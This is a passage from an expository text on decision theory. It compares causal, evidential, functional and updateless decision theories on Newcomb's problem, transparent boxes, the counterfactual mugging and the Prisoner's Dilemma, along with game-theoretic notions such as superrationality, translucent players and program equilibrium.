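The size of the effect depends on what the predictor bases its forecasts on, not only on how accurate they are. A predictor might be accurate because it uses people's age, sex and education, which happen to go with certain ways of deciding. Teaching everyone CDT wouldn't change those facts, so the same boxes would be full and everyone would be $1,000 better off than under EDT. But if the predictor uses eye movements or brain activity that a person's decision theory affects, its forecasts will change with the theory. Sjölander thinks the usual description of Newcomb's problem suggests this second kind of effect. If so, Wells's comparison with blue eyes fails as a reply to Greene,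 although it may still be right about people already facing the boxes.

### From a smoking case to a real predictor

Neal (2026) argues in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that someone could build a moderately accurate predictor today, and that people who faced it should take both boxes. Neal starts from the smoking case, where nearly everyone agrees that smoking is rational, and changes it step by step.

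In the usual smoking lesion case, a lesion or gene causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. Neal first supposes that everyone enjoys smoking equally and knows that it is harmless, but that the lesion makes people more likely to follow a decision rule, such as CDT, that tells them to smoke. The tickle defence then fails, because no desire reveals the lesion before the agent chooses. EDT therefore seems to recommend abstaining. Neal thinks the agent should still smoke, because the causal facts that made smoking sensible haven't changed.

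In an *impersonal* Newcomb problem, the predictor makes a single forecast for a whole population and fills everyone's opaque box if most people in it would take one box. Participants know that the share of one-boxers is either 80% or 20%, but not which. Someone who considers both equally likely, and herself typical, should be 80% confident that the majority chooses as she does. One-boxing then has an EDT value of $800,000 and two-boxing one of $201,000. But everyone's opaque box has the same contents, so the two-boxers in a population are always $1,000 richer than the one-boxers. One-boxers therefore cannot object that the two-boxers around them end up poorer.

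Neal's predictor sorts people into categories by facts such as height, birthplace and whether they have studied philosophy. In one example, 80% of people are in a category where 5% would take one box, and the rest are in a category where 55% would. If the predictor forecasts one-boxing for everyone in the smaller category and for a random 13.9% of the larger one, its forecasts are 77% accurate for both one-boxers and two-boxers. This is far above the 50.05% accuracy at which EDT starts to favour one-boxing.

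One-boxers then average about $770,000 and two-boxers about $231,000. But within each category, everyone has the same chance of a full box, so two-boxers average $1,000 more. One-boxers do better overall only because most of them are in the category whose boxes are full.

If an agent knew her category and how the predictor treats it, she would learn nothing more about the box from her choice. EDT would then recommend two-boxing too, and this would not be a real Newcomb problem. The predictor would also need to survey people who believed they were facing the real choice, so it would have to deceive them about its accuracy. Neal thinks someone with enough money and "flexible ethical principles" could do this.

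Committed evidentialists can reject the first step. They accepted smoking because of the tickle defence, and Neal has removed that defence. But the impersonal case should trouble them, because it separates the evidence an act provides from any advantage over other people in the same situation. It also makes the wealth argument look much weaker when the predictor relies on fixed facts about people, and Sjölander's threshold favours CDT in that case too.

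Neal reaches the opposite verdict about a predictor who is almost never wrong. Such accuracy would require simulating each participant's thoughts in detail, and if the simulation is conscious, an agent can't tell whether she is the simulation or the person being simulated. If she is the simulation, the predictor hasn't filled the box yet, and her choice will determine whether it contains the million. Neal concludes that CDT recommends taking one box, because her choice may affect the contents.

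## Functional decision theory and states known not to obtain

Functional decision theory (FDT), which ranks the possible outputs of an agent's decision procedure, also recommends one-boxing against a predictor who models the agent in detail, but not because the agent might be a simulation. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) sets out the theory at length. In Newcomb's problem, FDT mainly changes which facts count as part of the state. In other cases, it recommends that an agent who can see which state she is in choose the worse of two acts in that state.

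### Choosing an output

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the world. If both work properly, both display 7336 when someone enters 6288 + 1048. The displays match because the calculators compute the same function, not because either display causes the other. Yudkowsky and Soares call this connection *subjunctive dependence*. It includes ordinary causal dependence, such as that of a scribe who copies down a calculator's answers and would write something else if the display were different. But it excludes coincidences. If both calculators happen to be pink, replacing one with a green one leaves the other pink.

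A predictor who models the agent's reasoning is like the second calculator. An FDT agent therefore decides as follows:

1. She identifies the procedure she is using and its input, which includes her beliefs, her goals and what she has observed.
2. For each available act, she supposes that the procedure outputs that act on that input.
3. She works out what else would then be different, including any accurate model of her, and holds everything else fixed.
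4. She chooses the act with the highest expected value on these suppositions.

As a formula,

FDT value of A = E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = A)].

Here E[V] is the expected value of the outcome, P stands for the agent's probabilities, G for a graph of what depends on what, and x for her observations. The *do* operator comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation. It sets one variable, updates everything that depends on it in the graph, and leaves the rest alone. In the same notation,

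CDT value of A = E[V | do(Act = A), Obs = x].

FDT differs from CDT in two ways. It sets the output of the agent's procedure rather than her physical act, and it uses what she has observed only to pick out which output to set, whereas CDT conditions on it. In the original Newcomb's problem she observes nothing relevant, so only the first difference matters. The forecast varies with the output, so the FDT values of one-boxing and two-boxing equal their EDT values.

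FDT differs from EDT in the smoking case. The gene doesn't model anyone's reasoning, so the chance of cancer is the same whichever output the agent supposes, and she should smoke.

The tickle defence lets EDT agree about smoking, but it doesn't help with a blackmail case that Soares and Fallenstein devised in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015). An honest predictor finds out whether a woman's house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. He sends her a letter if and only if either the house has no termites and she will pay him $1,000 on reading the letter, or the house has termites and she won't pay.

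Once she has the letter, paying is conclusive evidence that she has no termites, so under EDT she should pay. Under FDT she should refuse, because her procedure's output affects whether she gets a letter but not whether she has termites. If the chance of termites is t, refusing costs her $1,000,000 × t on average. Paying costs her the same amount plus $1,000 × (1 − t).

### Which facts does FDT hold fixed?

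Defenders of FDT can accept Wedgwood's claim that an agent can't affect which state is actual, but they deny that an accurate forecast of her choice belongs to the state. Yudkowsky and Soares don't think anything travels back in time. They think holding the forecast fixed while changing the act is like imagining that a working calculator displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048.

For an FDT agent, the state can include whether the predictor made a mistake, but not what is in the opaque box. If the columns are "the predictor is correct" and "the predictor is mistaken", FDT passes the constant-shift test, as EDT does. If the columns are instead the contents of the box, adding $1,000,000 to the "empty" column changes which act FDT recommends.

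Yudkowsky and Soares answer the dominance argument in the same way. They argue that each theory has its own notion of dominance, which depends on what the theory holds fixed, so dominance can't settle which theory is right.

FDT's advice therefore depends on how the predictor works. William MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), imagines a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. This predictor doesn't model anyone's reasoning, so FDT seems to recommend two-boxing. Neal makes a similar point about the predictor that sorts people by facts such as height and birthplace. Any force the wealth argument has against CDT in that case applies equally to FDT.

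Abram Demski, who defends FDT in replies to MacAskill, accepts that it may recommend two-boxing against some weak predictors. He adds that the connection can also be partial. For example, some Scots might two-box because of a fairy tale they read as children. If one of them had chosen differently, the others might have too, but perhaps not enough of them to change the forecast.

MacAskill also objects that a tiny change in how a predictor works could reverse FDT's advice. Demski replies that every theory that maximises expected value has such tipping points. This is true, but in ordinary cases the two acts are nearly equal in value at the tipping point. In MacAskill's cases, the advice could switch while one act is much better than the other, unless dependence comes in degrees.

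### Supposing a mathematical falsehood

If a procedure outputs one-boxing on a given input, that output is mathematically necessary. To evaluate two-boxing, an FDT agent must ask what would follow if this fact were false. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of how to do this. Their formula takes the graph G as given, and they call discovering such graphs perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. But they think people already reason well enough about mathematical falsehoods, as when they consider how elliptic curves would behave if Fermat's last theorem were false.

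Schwarz refereed a version of the FDT paper for a philosophy journal and explains his doubts in *On Functional Decision Theory*. In a proof by contradiction, mathematicians suppose something false and accept whatever follows, and everything follows from a contradiction. By that standard, if FDT recommended two-boxing, the opaque box would be empty, but it would also contain a million dollars and a round square.

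He asks why the agent doesn't instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who takes both boxes. This supposition is mathematically possible, but we would still need to know what else to change along with it. If she simply treated the supposition as evidence, being the kind of agent who smokes would be evidence of having the gene, and FDT would lose its advantage over EDT.

MacAskill doubts that there is even a fact about which procedure something runs. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. The two calculators compute different functions if the sign means the same thing in both places, but the same function if its meaning is reversed. A defender can reply that the notation doesn't matter, because we can still predict one display from the other. But the fact that someone is Scottish is also evidence about their choice, and FDT is supposed to ignore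 that kind of evidence.

Demski concedes that this is a serious difficulty but thinks CDT shares it, since CDT takes the causal structure of a problem as given. CDT's trouble with deterministic laws somewhat supports this view. Still, scientists can discover causes by experiment, and Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that nobody has a comparable method for subjunctive dependence.

### Transparent boxes and a ride out of the desert

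The dispute so far is about what belongs to the state, but it changes when the agent can see everything that matters. In Gary Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the second box if and only if she predicted that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would leave the $1,000 behind. The agent sees that both boxes are full.

Here CDT and EDT agree on taking everything, whereas FDT recommends leaving the $1,000. Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate, and the agent would take the $1,000 if the second box were empty. Before she sees the boxes, the two policies are worth:

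- Leave the $1,000 if both are full: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010
- Take everything if both are full: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

An FDT agent still uses these averages when she sees the million and has no doubt that it is there. She reasons that if her procedure's response to a full box were to take everything, the box would probably have been empty.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds a hitchhiker dying in the desert and offers her a lift if she will pay $1,000 from a cash machine in the city. The driver can't enforce the deal but detects lies with 99% accuracy. Being left behind would be as bad for the hitchhiker as losing $1,000,000. Should the hitchhiker pay once she is safely in the city?

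Under CDT and EDT, she should not pay, since paying can no longer affect whether she gets the lift. If she can foresee that she won't pay, she can't honestly promise to, and the driver will probably leave her behind. Under FDT, she should pay, because the policy of paying costs her 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990 on average, while the policy of refusing costs her $990,000.

The two cases have the same structure, and adding $1,001,000 to every outcome in the hitchhiker's case gives exactly the payoffs of the transparent boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore think it is inconsistent to pay the driver but take both boxes, and suggest that people do so because of how the stories are told. But they also mention that a hitchhiker who doesn't pay betrays someone who saved her life. If she cares about keeping her word, paying may be the better act for her in the city, and CDT can recommend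 it too. The cases are equivalent only if she cares about nothing but the money and her survival.

### The bomb in the left-hand box

In MacAskill's own case, the agent owes no one gratitude. She must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box is empty and costs $100 to take. The left-hand box is free but contains a bomb that will burn her to death. A long-dead predictor simulated her and put the bomb there if and only if the simulation took the right-hand box. The predictor left a note saying it had forecast that she would take the right-hand box. It errs once in a trillion trillion times. The agent is the last person in the universe, has a happy life and will never face another prediction.

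According to MacAskill, FDT recommends the left-hand box. If her procedure outputs "left", there is almost certainly no bomb, and she saves $100. Let D be the dollar equivalent of the harm to her of burning to death. The policy of taking the left-hand box costs D divided by a trillion trillion on average, which is less than $100 if D is less than a hundred trillion trillion dollars. But now that she sees the bomb, taking that box costs her D.

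| | Average value before she sees the state | Value once she sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent boxes: leave the $1,000 | $990,010 | $1,000,000 |
| Transparent boxes: take everything | $11,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Hitchhiker: pay | −$10,990 | −$1,000 |
| Hitchhiker: refuse | −$990,000 | $0 |
| Bomb: left-hand box | −D ÷ a trillion trillion | −D |
| Bomb: right-hand box | −$100 | −$100 |

In each case, FDT ranks the acts by the middle column, and CDT and EDT rank them by the right-hand one. MacAskill argues that any decision theory should satisfy Guaranteed Payoffs, the principle that an agent who knows the state and the payoff of every act should choose the act with the highest payoff. This principle is much weaker than Gandalf's because it applies only when the agent is certain. Wedgwood's argument begins with such an agent, for whom CDT, EDT and benchmark theory all recommend the same act.

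Demski replies that the case makes it almost impossible for someone who would take the left-hand box to find a bomb there. He compares the agent who complains about the bomb to a gambler who bets at excellent odds, loses, and then says the bet was irrational. He thinks we should judge a choice by the probabilities that define the problem, including the probabilities of outcomes the agent has since ruled out.

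The comparison isn't quite fair, because the gambler has already lost her stake, while the agent can still walk away for $100. The agent is more like a gambler who sees the dice land badly and can take her money back. Demski could answer that nobody would offer such good odds to a gambler who would do that. This explains why she would want to be someone who lets the bet stand, but she still gains nothing by letting it stand now.

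Another comment on MacAskill's essay points out that the case doesn't specify what the simulation saw. If it saw an empty left-hand box, it would have taken that box, so a real bomb means that the predictor made a mistake. What the agent does on seeing a bomb then has no bearing on the forecast, so even FDT recommends paying the $100. FDT recommends taking the left-hand box only if the simulation also saw a bomb, and then she can't be sure that she isn't the simulation. But if she cares only about what happens to her, this gives her no reason to take the left-hand box, because the simulation gains nothing by saving someone else $100.

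### The counterfactual mugging

An FDT agent in these cases can at least say that if she were disposed to choose differently, she would probably be seeing something else. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* removes this defence. Omega, an honest and reliable predictor, has tossed a fair coin. If it had landed heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, provided she would have paid $100 on tails. It landed tails, and Omega now asks for the $100.

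| | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy of paying on tails | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Policy of refusing on tails | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The coin would have landed tails whatever her policy was, so the toss is part of the state on every theory considered so far. Paying now costs $100, and its only benefit is in a state that she knows isn't actual. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, she should refuse under CDT and EDT and pay under updateless decision theory. She should also pay under FDT as Yudkowsky and Soares define it, because their formula doesn't condition on the observation of tails.

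*Embedded Agency* (2019) presents a card game that is equivalent to this example but doesn't need an all-knowing predictor. Alice draws a high or a low card and may show it to Bob, who understands how she thinks. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If her card is low, she can reduce her loss to zero by showing it. But if she would always do this, Bob will know that any card she hides is high, so she will lose $1 whenever she draws a high card, or 50 cents a game on average. If she never shows her card, Bob's probability stays at one half and she loses 25 cents every game. This policy requires Alice to accept an avoidable loss of 25 cents when she sees that her card is low, so that she loses less in games where it is high.

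Suppose instead that Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid had it landed the other way. Agents who always pay end up $9,900 richer in the actual state, whichever it is, and those who never pay get nothing. Yet refusing is still $100 better as an act, because the $10,000 depends on what the agent would have done if the coin had landed the other way. This case is harder for critics of FDT than the original, since they can't say that payers sacrificed money for a state that didn't happen.

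### Updateless decision theory

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009, before FDT had its name. A UDT agent ranks whole policies, each of which fixes an act for every observation she might make. She uses her *prior* probabilities, which are those she had before observing anything:

UDT value of policy π = Σ Pr(K) × V(π, K).

The sum runs over facts that don't depend on her policy, such as the coin toss or whether a predictor makes a mistake. The sum still includes K after she learns that K is false.

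UDT therefore passes the constant-shift test for policies. If Omega gave her an extra $1,000,000 on heads regardless of her policy, paying would still be $10,000 better on heads and $100 worse on tails. UDT doesn't compare how good heads is with how good tails is. It conflicts with Wedgwood's argument because it keeps counting heads after she has seen tails.

UDT still lets a person's choices depend on her evidence. MacAskill objects that someone whose prior favoured avocado sandwiches would have to keep choosing avocado after discovering that she prefers hummus. Demski replies that the best policy, judged by the prior, is to eat whichever sandwich she turns out to like. In most everyday choices, following the best policy leads her to the same act as updating on her evidence.

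*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) describes FDT as updatelessness combined with a different notion of causality. An agent could accept either idea without the other. Someone who accepted subjunctive dependence but still conditioned on what she saw would take one box in Newcomb's problem but both in the transparent version, and she would refuse Omega's request.

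The same paper points out that choosing policies isn't enough to make an agent updateless. If she compares policies after conditioning on tails, the policy of paying just loses her $100. To get UDT's result, she also has to compare the policies without conditioning on tails.

Ranking whole policies can also give a different answer from setting one output at a time. Suppose Omega shows the agent the result of a coin toss and offers her three buttons. Button C pays $3. Buttons A and B each pay $4 if she would have pressed the same button had the coin landed the other way, and nothing otherwise. If she sets one output at a time and thinks she would have been equally likely to press each button on the other result, A and B are worth about $1.33 each, so she presses C, even though the policy of always pressing A is worth $4.

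Whether FDT gets the $4 depends on whether supposing a different output for heads also changes the output for tails. Schwarz complains that Yudkowsky and Soares don't settle questions of this kind. In notes to their paper, Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a version of FDT that selects policies, and that as far as they can tell, the choice of version matters only when there are several agents. The three-button case suggests that it can also matter when there is only one.

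Demski considers UDT the clearer theory and describes FDT as an umbrella term for similar views. If a problem has one agent and a known set of chances and choices, UDT needs no false mathematical assumptions. The agent picks the plan with the highest expected value at the start, even if some steps may not be the best choice when she reaches them. But as *Embedded Agency* notes, this makes sense only if her earlier self could foresee every possible situation. Nobody's prior is that complete, so people can't follow UDT exactly.

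### Judging the policy or judging the act

Yudkowsky and Soares give three arguments for leaving the $1,000 in the transparent case. First, CDT and EDT agents would both commit in advance to leaving it if they could. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to make a commitment, it is also rational to act as if one had made it. Second, FDT agents never pay to avoid information, as EDT agents sometimes do. Third, agents who leave the $1,000 end up richer. Yudkowsky and Soares think the first two arguments get their force from the third.

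They add that an agent who follows a good theory should want to keep following it. A CDT agent who expects to meet predictors will want to stop following CDT in those cases, if she can. An FDT agent will not want to stop following FDT, at least in problems where the outcome depends only on what she does or would do in that problem.

The opposing argument is that a reason to choose an act now must be something the act might achieve, given what the agent knows. If she knows that the coin landed tails, paying can't get her the $10,000. People who buy fire insurance and have no fire needn't regret the premium, since they paid it when a fire was still possible. Omega's request is like an insurer asking for the premium after a year without a fire.

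Schwarz raises this objection with a case of blackmail. FDT tells the victim not to pay even $1 to avoid ruin, because a reliable blackmailer would probably have left him alone if he were the kind of person who refuses. Schwarz replies, "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He admits that he can't prove this from premises both sides accept.

A defender of FDT will say that the agent's reason for acting comes from the policy, and that no single act has to produce the benefits that make the policy good. The two sides therefore disagree about whether an act is good because it is part of the best policy. The policy's success can't settle this, because both sides agree that it was the better policy to have before the observation.

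Schwarz also denies that FDT agents always do better, even over a lifetime. In his Procreation case, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist and be miserable. FDT therefore recommends having children. A CDT agent in his position would have none and be happier.

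A commenter replied that FDT makes the man more likely to exist. Schwarz answered that he saw no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better here. The man chooses a generation too late to help himself, so Procreation is like the hitchhiker's case, except that he had no earlier moment, as she did, when he wanted to be able to promise.

### FDT as advice about commitment or design

Many of FDT's critics accept that it identifies something worth having. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz grants that an agent who knows about Newcomb's problem before the predictor acts should bind herself to take one box if she can. But he says that when the boxes arrive, she is carrying out a plan she can no longer change, rather than deciding to take one box.

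It is less clear that people should bind themselves without knowing which problems lie ahead. Schwarz describes Newcomb's Revenge, in which a demon fills the opaque box if and only if she predicts that the agent would take *both* boxes in the original problem. Everyone takes both boxes in this version, but committed one-boxers get $1,000 and two-boxers get $1,001,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares would call this unfair, since the payoff depends on how the agent would behave in a different problem. Schwarz sees no important difference between the two demons. A better reply, from a commenter on his post, is that people often reward others for seeming trustworthy and rarely punish them for it. If so, the case for binding depends on how people behave, and could reverse if they behaved differently.

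MacAskill proposes to apply CDT separately to acts, characters and rules. Taking both transparent boxes is then the right act, even though the right character to have is one that would leave the $1,000. On this view, FDT assesses ways of making decisions and CDT assesses acts, so they aren't rivals. Demski replies that separating these levels only makes the conflict clearer. In his view, the best procedure should recommend the best policy, and the best policy should consist of the best acts. MacAskill has to accept that the best kind of person will sometimes choose wrongly, but this isn't absurd, since a hot temper can protect someone from being cheated and still lead to foolish fights.

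*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* treats this as a question of design and argues that if we are building an agent that blackmailers might target, we should build one that refuses to pay. Schwarz agrees that this could be useful, but he would change the agent's values instead of its decision theory. A CDT agent with enough pride to prefer ruin to submission would also refuse, and blackmailers who knew this would leave it alone. His design doesn't conflict with Gandalf's principle because the agent gains something from refusing in the actual state.

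Others think the problem lies in how philosophers describe predictors. *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) is a dialogue published by MIRI, where Yudkowsky and Soares worked on FDT. In it, a correspondent suggests that FDT may be a way of stating problems with very accurate predictors so that standard methods give the right answer, rather than a new decision rule.

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a post published in July 2026, concedes that FDT may be badly defined but says that well-defined variants can achieve its aims. It argues that decision theory starts to become game theory when a predictor forecasts what someone would do in a situation that may never arise. This is meant to explain why FDT's advice can look irrational in an unlucky branch. It explains well how a sensible plan can include a terrible step, but MacAskill's agent still has to decide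 whether to take that step.

The commitment reading gives her a plausible answer. Before the predictor acts, binding herself to take the left-hand box would save $100 at almost no risk, and CDT itself would recommend it. If she did bind herself, she no longer has a choice; otherwise, she should pay the $100.

However, this reading doesn't reproduce all of UDT's prescriptions. Suppose Omega's coin landed tails before the agent existed, and the result was the first thing she learned. She could never have expected to gain by committing to pay. Under UDT, she should still hand over the $100, because her prior gives heads a probability of one half.

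## Copies and agents that model one another

Often, the fact that an agent can't control is what someone else will do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players in separate rooms each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Here are one player's payoffs, and the other player faces the same table:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

If we treat the other player's move as the state, defecting is better by 1 in each state. Neither player can affect the other's move, so defecting causally dominates cooperating. Yet each player gets 1 if both defect and 2 if both cooperate.

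### Playing against a copy

Suppose the other player is an exact copy of the agent, and both know it. A CDT agent defects, her copy does the same, and each gets 1. An FDT agent considers what would follow from each possible output of the procedure she shares with her copy. She would get 2 if it output "cooperate" and 1 if it output "defect", so she cooperates. Yudkowsky and Soares use this case to introduce FDT. They note that EDT also recommends cooperating, because learning that one had cooperated would be good news.

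EDT can recommend cooperating even if the players are only similar. Let m be the probability that their moves match, whichever move the agent makes. The EDT values are:

- Cooperate: m × 2 + (1 − m) × 0 = 2m
- Defect: m × 1 + (1 − m) × 3 = 3 − 2m

So an EDT agent cooperates if m is above 3/4. Lewis showed in 1979 that playing against a twin is a version of Newcomb's problem. Cooperating is like taking only an opaque box that holds 2 or nothing, and defecting is like also taking a clear box that holds 1. The 75% threshold is much higher than the 50.05% in the usual version because the smaller prize is half the larger one, instead of a thousandth of it.

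CDT, EDT and FDT can all use the same formula here. Let q(C) be the probability that the other player cooperates if the agent cooperates, and q(D) the probability that the other player cooperates if she defects. Cooperating is worth 2q(C) and defecting is worth 1 + 2q(D), so she should cooperate if

q(C) − q(D) > 1/2.

The theories interpret "if" differently, so they disagree about how much more likely the other player is to cooperate if you cooperate than if you defect. For CDT, the difference in probability is zero when the players can't influence each other. For EDT it is 2m − 1, where m is the probability that the players choose alike. For FDT it is 1 with an exact copy, and with an imperfect copy it depends on how much of the similarity comes from shared reasoning. Wedgwood's rule favours defecting however similar the players are, just as it favours two-boxing in Newcomb's problem however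 accurate the predictor is.

Neal also thinks defecting is right. He argues that the Prisoner's Dilemma is more like the impersonal Newcomb problem, in which the predictor makes a single forecast for a whole population, than the standard one. This is plausible for two people who merely think alike, but exact copies are a harder case. Neal's argument that the agent might be the predictor's simulation doesn't carry over to copies, because even if the agent can't tell which copy she is, she knows that cooperating will reduce her own payoff by 1 and increase the other player's by 2. CDT would recommend cooperating if she cared about her copy as much as herself. If she cares only about herself, she needs EDT or FDT to justify cooperating.

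### Nash equilibrium holds the other moves fixed

Game theorists usually predict mutual defection, because it is the only *Nash equilibrium* of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a Nash equilibrium, no player could do better by changing only their own move. Write s for player i's move, s′ for any other move that player could make, and r for everyone else's moves. The condition is

uᵢ(s, r) ≥ uᵢ(s′, r),

where uᵢ is player i's payoff. Since r is the same on both sides, each player compares moves within the actual state, which consists of the moves that the others in fact make. Fourny (2017), in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, spells out the assumption behind this: if one player had chosen differently, the others would still have made the same moves. He regards it as CDT's view of free choice applied to games.

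Nash equilibrium passes the constant-shift test. Suppose a sponsor pays each player 2 whenever the other one defects:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 2 |
| Defect | 3 | 3 |

Defecting is still better by 1 in each column, and mutual defection is still the only equilibrium. But mutual defection now gives each player 3, while mutual cooperation gives each 2, so the game is no longer a dilemma. The original game was therefore a dilemma because of a level comparison, between the 2 in one column and the 1 in the other. Wedgwood can agree that in the original game both players would be better off if both cooperated, but he would add that neither can bring this about alone.

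### Superrationality and perfect prediction

Douglas Hofstadter proposed in 1983 that players in symmetric games, where everyone has the same options and payoffs, should treat the other players' moves as varying with their own. He argued that if reasoning dictates an answer, all ideal reasoners will reach it. They can therefore ignore any outcome in which their moves differ and choose whichever shared move is best for them all. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they compare a payoff of 2 each for mutual cooperation with 1 each for mutual defection, and cooperate. Hofstadter called this *superrationality*.

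Superrational players make the same move only because they reason in the same way, without detecting each other's choices. A causal theorist can accept that ideal reasoners all reach the same answer, but hold that the answer is to defect. Hofstadter's argument for cooperation also depends on the claim that a player may choose as if her own conclusion settled everyone else's.

Fourny extends the idea to asymmetric games. In one of his examples, a player we'll call Rosa chooses a row and another, Carl, chooses a column. Rosa receives the first number in the resulting cell, and Carl receives the second.

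| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 6, 8 | 1, 2 | 4, 4 |
| Middle | 3, 1 | 0, 7 | 2, 3 |
| Bottom | 7, 0 | 8, 5 | 5, 6 |

Bottom is Rosa's best move whatever Carl chooses, and Carl's best reply to it is Right. The Nash equilibrium is therefore Bottom and Right, which gives Rosa 5 and Carl 6. Both would prefer Top and Left, which gives Rosa 6 and Carl 8, but if Carl chooses Left, Rosa gains 1 by switching to Bottom.

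Fourny assumes that the players are rational and correctly foresee the outcome, and that this would still have been true if either had chosen differently. He then eliminates outcomes in rounds:

1. Rosa can guarantee herself 5 by choosing Bottom, and Carl can guarantee himself 3 by choosing Right. A player who foresaw getting less than this would have chosen differently. Only Top–Left, Bottom–Centre and Bottom–Right survive.
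2. Among these three outcomes, Top guarantees Rosa 6 and Left guarantees Carl 8. Carl would get only 5 in Bottom–Centre and 6 in Bottom–Right, so neither survives.

Top–Left remains, and Fourny calls it the *perfectly transparent equilibrium*. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the same method first eliminates the outcomes where only one player defects, and then mutual defection. In some games, no outcome survives. Fourny proves that if no player is indifferent between any two outcomes, at most one outcome survives, and that no other outcome is better for everyone than the surviving one.

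Rosa's choice of Top is hard to justify by comparing it with the alternatives. Bottom is better for her whatever Carl does, and it could give her a payoff of 8. But by the end of the elimination, Fourny's assumptions rule out every outcome in which she chooses Bottom, so they no longer determine what she would get by choosing it. He replies that choosing Bottom would show the assumptions were false. Determinism caused a similar problem by leaving the agent no other act to evaluate.

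### Translucent players

Halpern and Pass's *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (2013) considers games in which the other players may learn of a player's change of move before they act. In one example, two firms must each decide whether to sue the other. Suing brings a small reward r, and being sued costs a much larger sum p. Each firm discusses its decision with its board and believes that a plan to sue would leak with probability ε, in which case the other firm would sue too. A firm that expects to be sued only if its plan leaks does better by not suing whenever pε > r. With a penalty of 100 and a reward of 5, this holds when a leak is more than 5% likely.

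Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, apply this to a Prisoner's Dilemma where cooperating costs a player c and gives the other player b. Suppose a player intends to cooperate, thinks the other will cooperate with probability β, and thinks the other would detect a switch to defecting with probability α and defect in response. Cooperating is then rational if and only if

αβb > c.

In the game with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, b is 2 and c is 1, so αβ must exceed 1/2. This is the same condition as before, since q(C) is β and q(D) is β(1 − α). To favor cooperating, a player who is sure that the other intends to cooperate must think detection is more than 50% likely.

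Causal theorists can accept all this when the leak is real, because the agent can then affect the other player's move, as with the extortionist's decision to smash the windshield. But Capraro and Halpern want to explain why people cooperate in anonymous experiments, where they play over computers and nobody can detect a change of mind. They suggest that people bring beliefs from everyday life into the laboratory, and concede that these beliefs are arguably inappropriate there. If they are, the theory may explain why people cooperate without showing that they should.

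Halpern and Pass show that if players can believe anything about how others would respond, rationality rules out a move only when its best possible payoff is lower than another move's worst. Ruling out one move may then allow others to be ruled out. In Fourny's game, this process eliminates only Middle, because Middle gives Rosa at most 3 and Bottom gives her at least 5. It eliminates nothing in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because a cooperator might get 2 and a defector might get only 1.

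### Programs that read each other

In Moshe Tennenholtz's *program equilibrium* (2004), the connection between the players is explicit because each submits a computer program that reads the other player's program and then makes a move. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) defines a program equilibrium as a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs.

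One of Tennenholtz's programs, now known as CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. Here are a player's payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma for three possible programs:

| | Other submits CliqueBot | Other submits "always defect" | Other submits "always cooperate" |
|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Always defect | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Always cooperate | 0 | 0 | 2 |

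CliqueBot is at least as good as either alternative in every column. If both players submit it, both cooperate, and neither can gain by submitting something else. The state is now the other player's program, so no level comparison is necessary. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) makes this explicit in its definition, in which each player holds the other programs constant when considering a change to their own. Wedgwood and causal theorists can therefore recommend submitting CliqueBot while still recommending defection to two people in sealed rooms.

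CliqueBot will defect against a program that differs from it by a single character. Duclaux and colleagues discuss a more tolerant program, DupocBot, which cooperates if it can find a sufficiently short proof that the other program will cooperate with it. Andrew Critch and colleagues proved in 2022 that two DupocBots cooperate if the limit on the length of the proof is high enough. This result is not obvious, since each must first prove that a program just like itself will cooperate.

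Rosa and Carl could also reach Top–Left by submitting programs that read each other's code. Rosa's program plays Top if Carl has submitted the agreed program and Bottom otherwise, so Carl can get at most 6 by submitting anything else. Carl's program plays Left if Rosa has submitted hers and Right otherwise, so she can get at most 5 by deviating. But the programs "always play Bottom" and "always play Right" are also an equilibrium, so reading each other's code doesn't guarantee the better outcome.

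The concepts make different assumptions about what would happen if Rosa changed her move:

| Concept | Carl's response | How he would come to respond | Result in Fourny's game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | None | He doesn't detect the change | Bottom–Right |
| Superrationality | He makes the same change | He reasons exactly as she does | Doesn't apply |
| Perfect prediction | He replies rationally to her new move | He would have foreseen it | Top–Left |
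| Translucent players | Whatever Rosa believes he would do | A leak or a visible sign of her intention | Any outcome without Middle |
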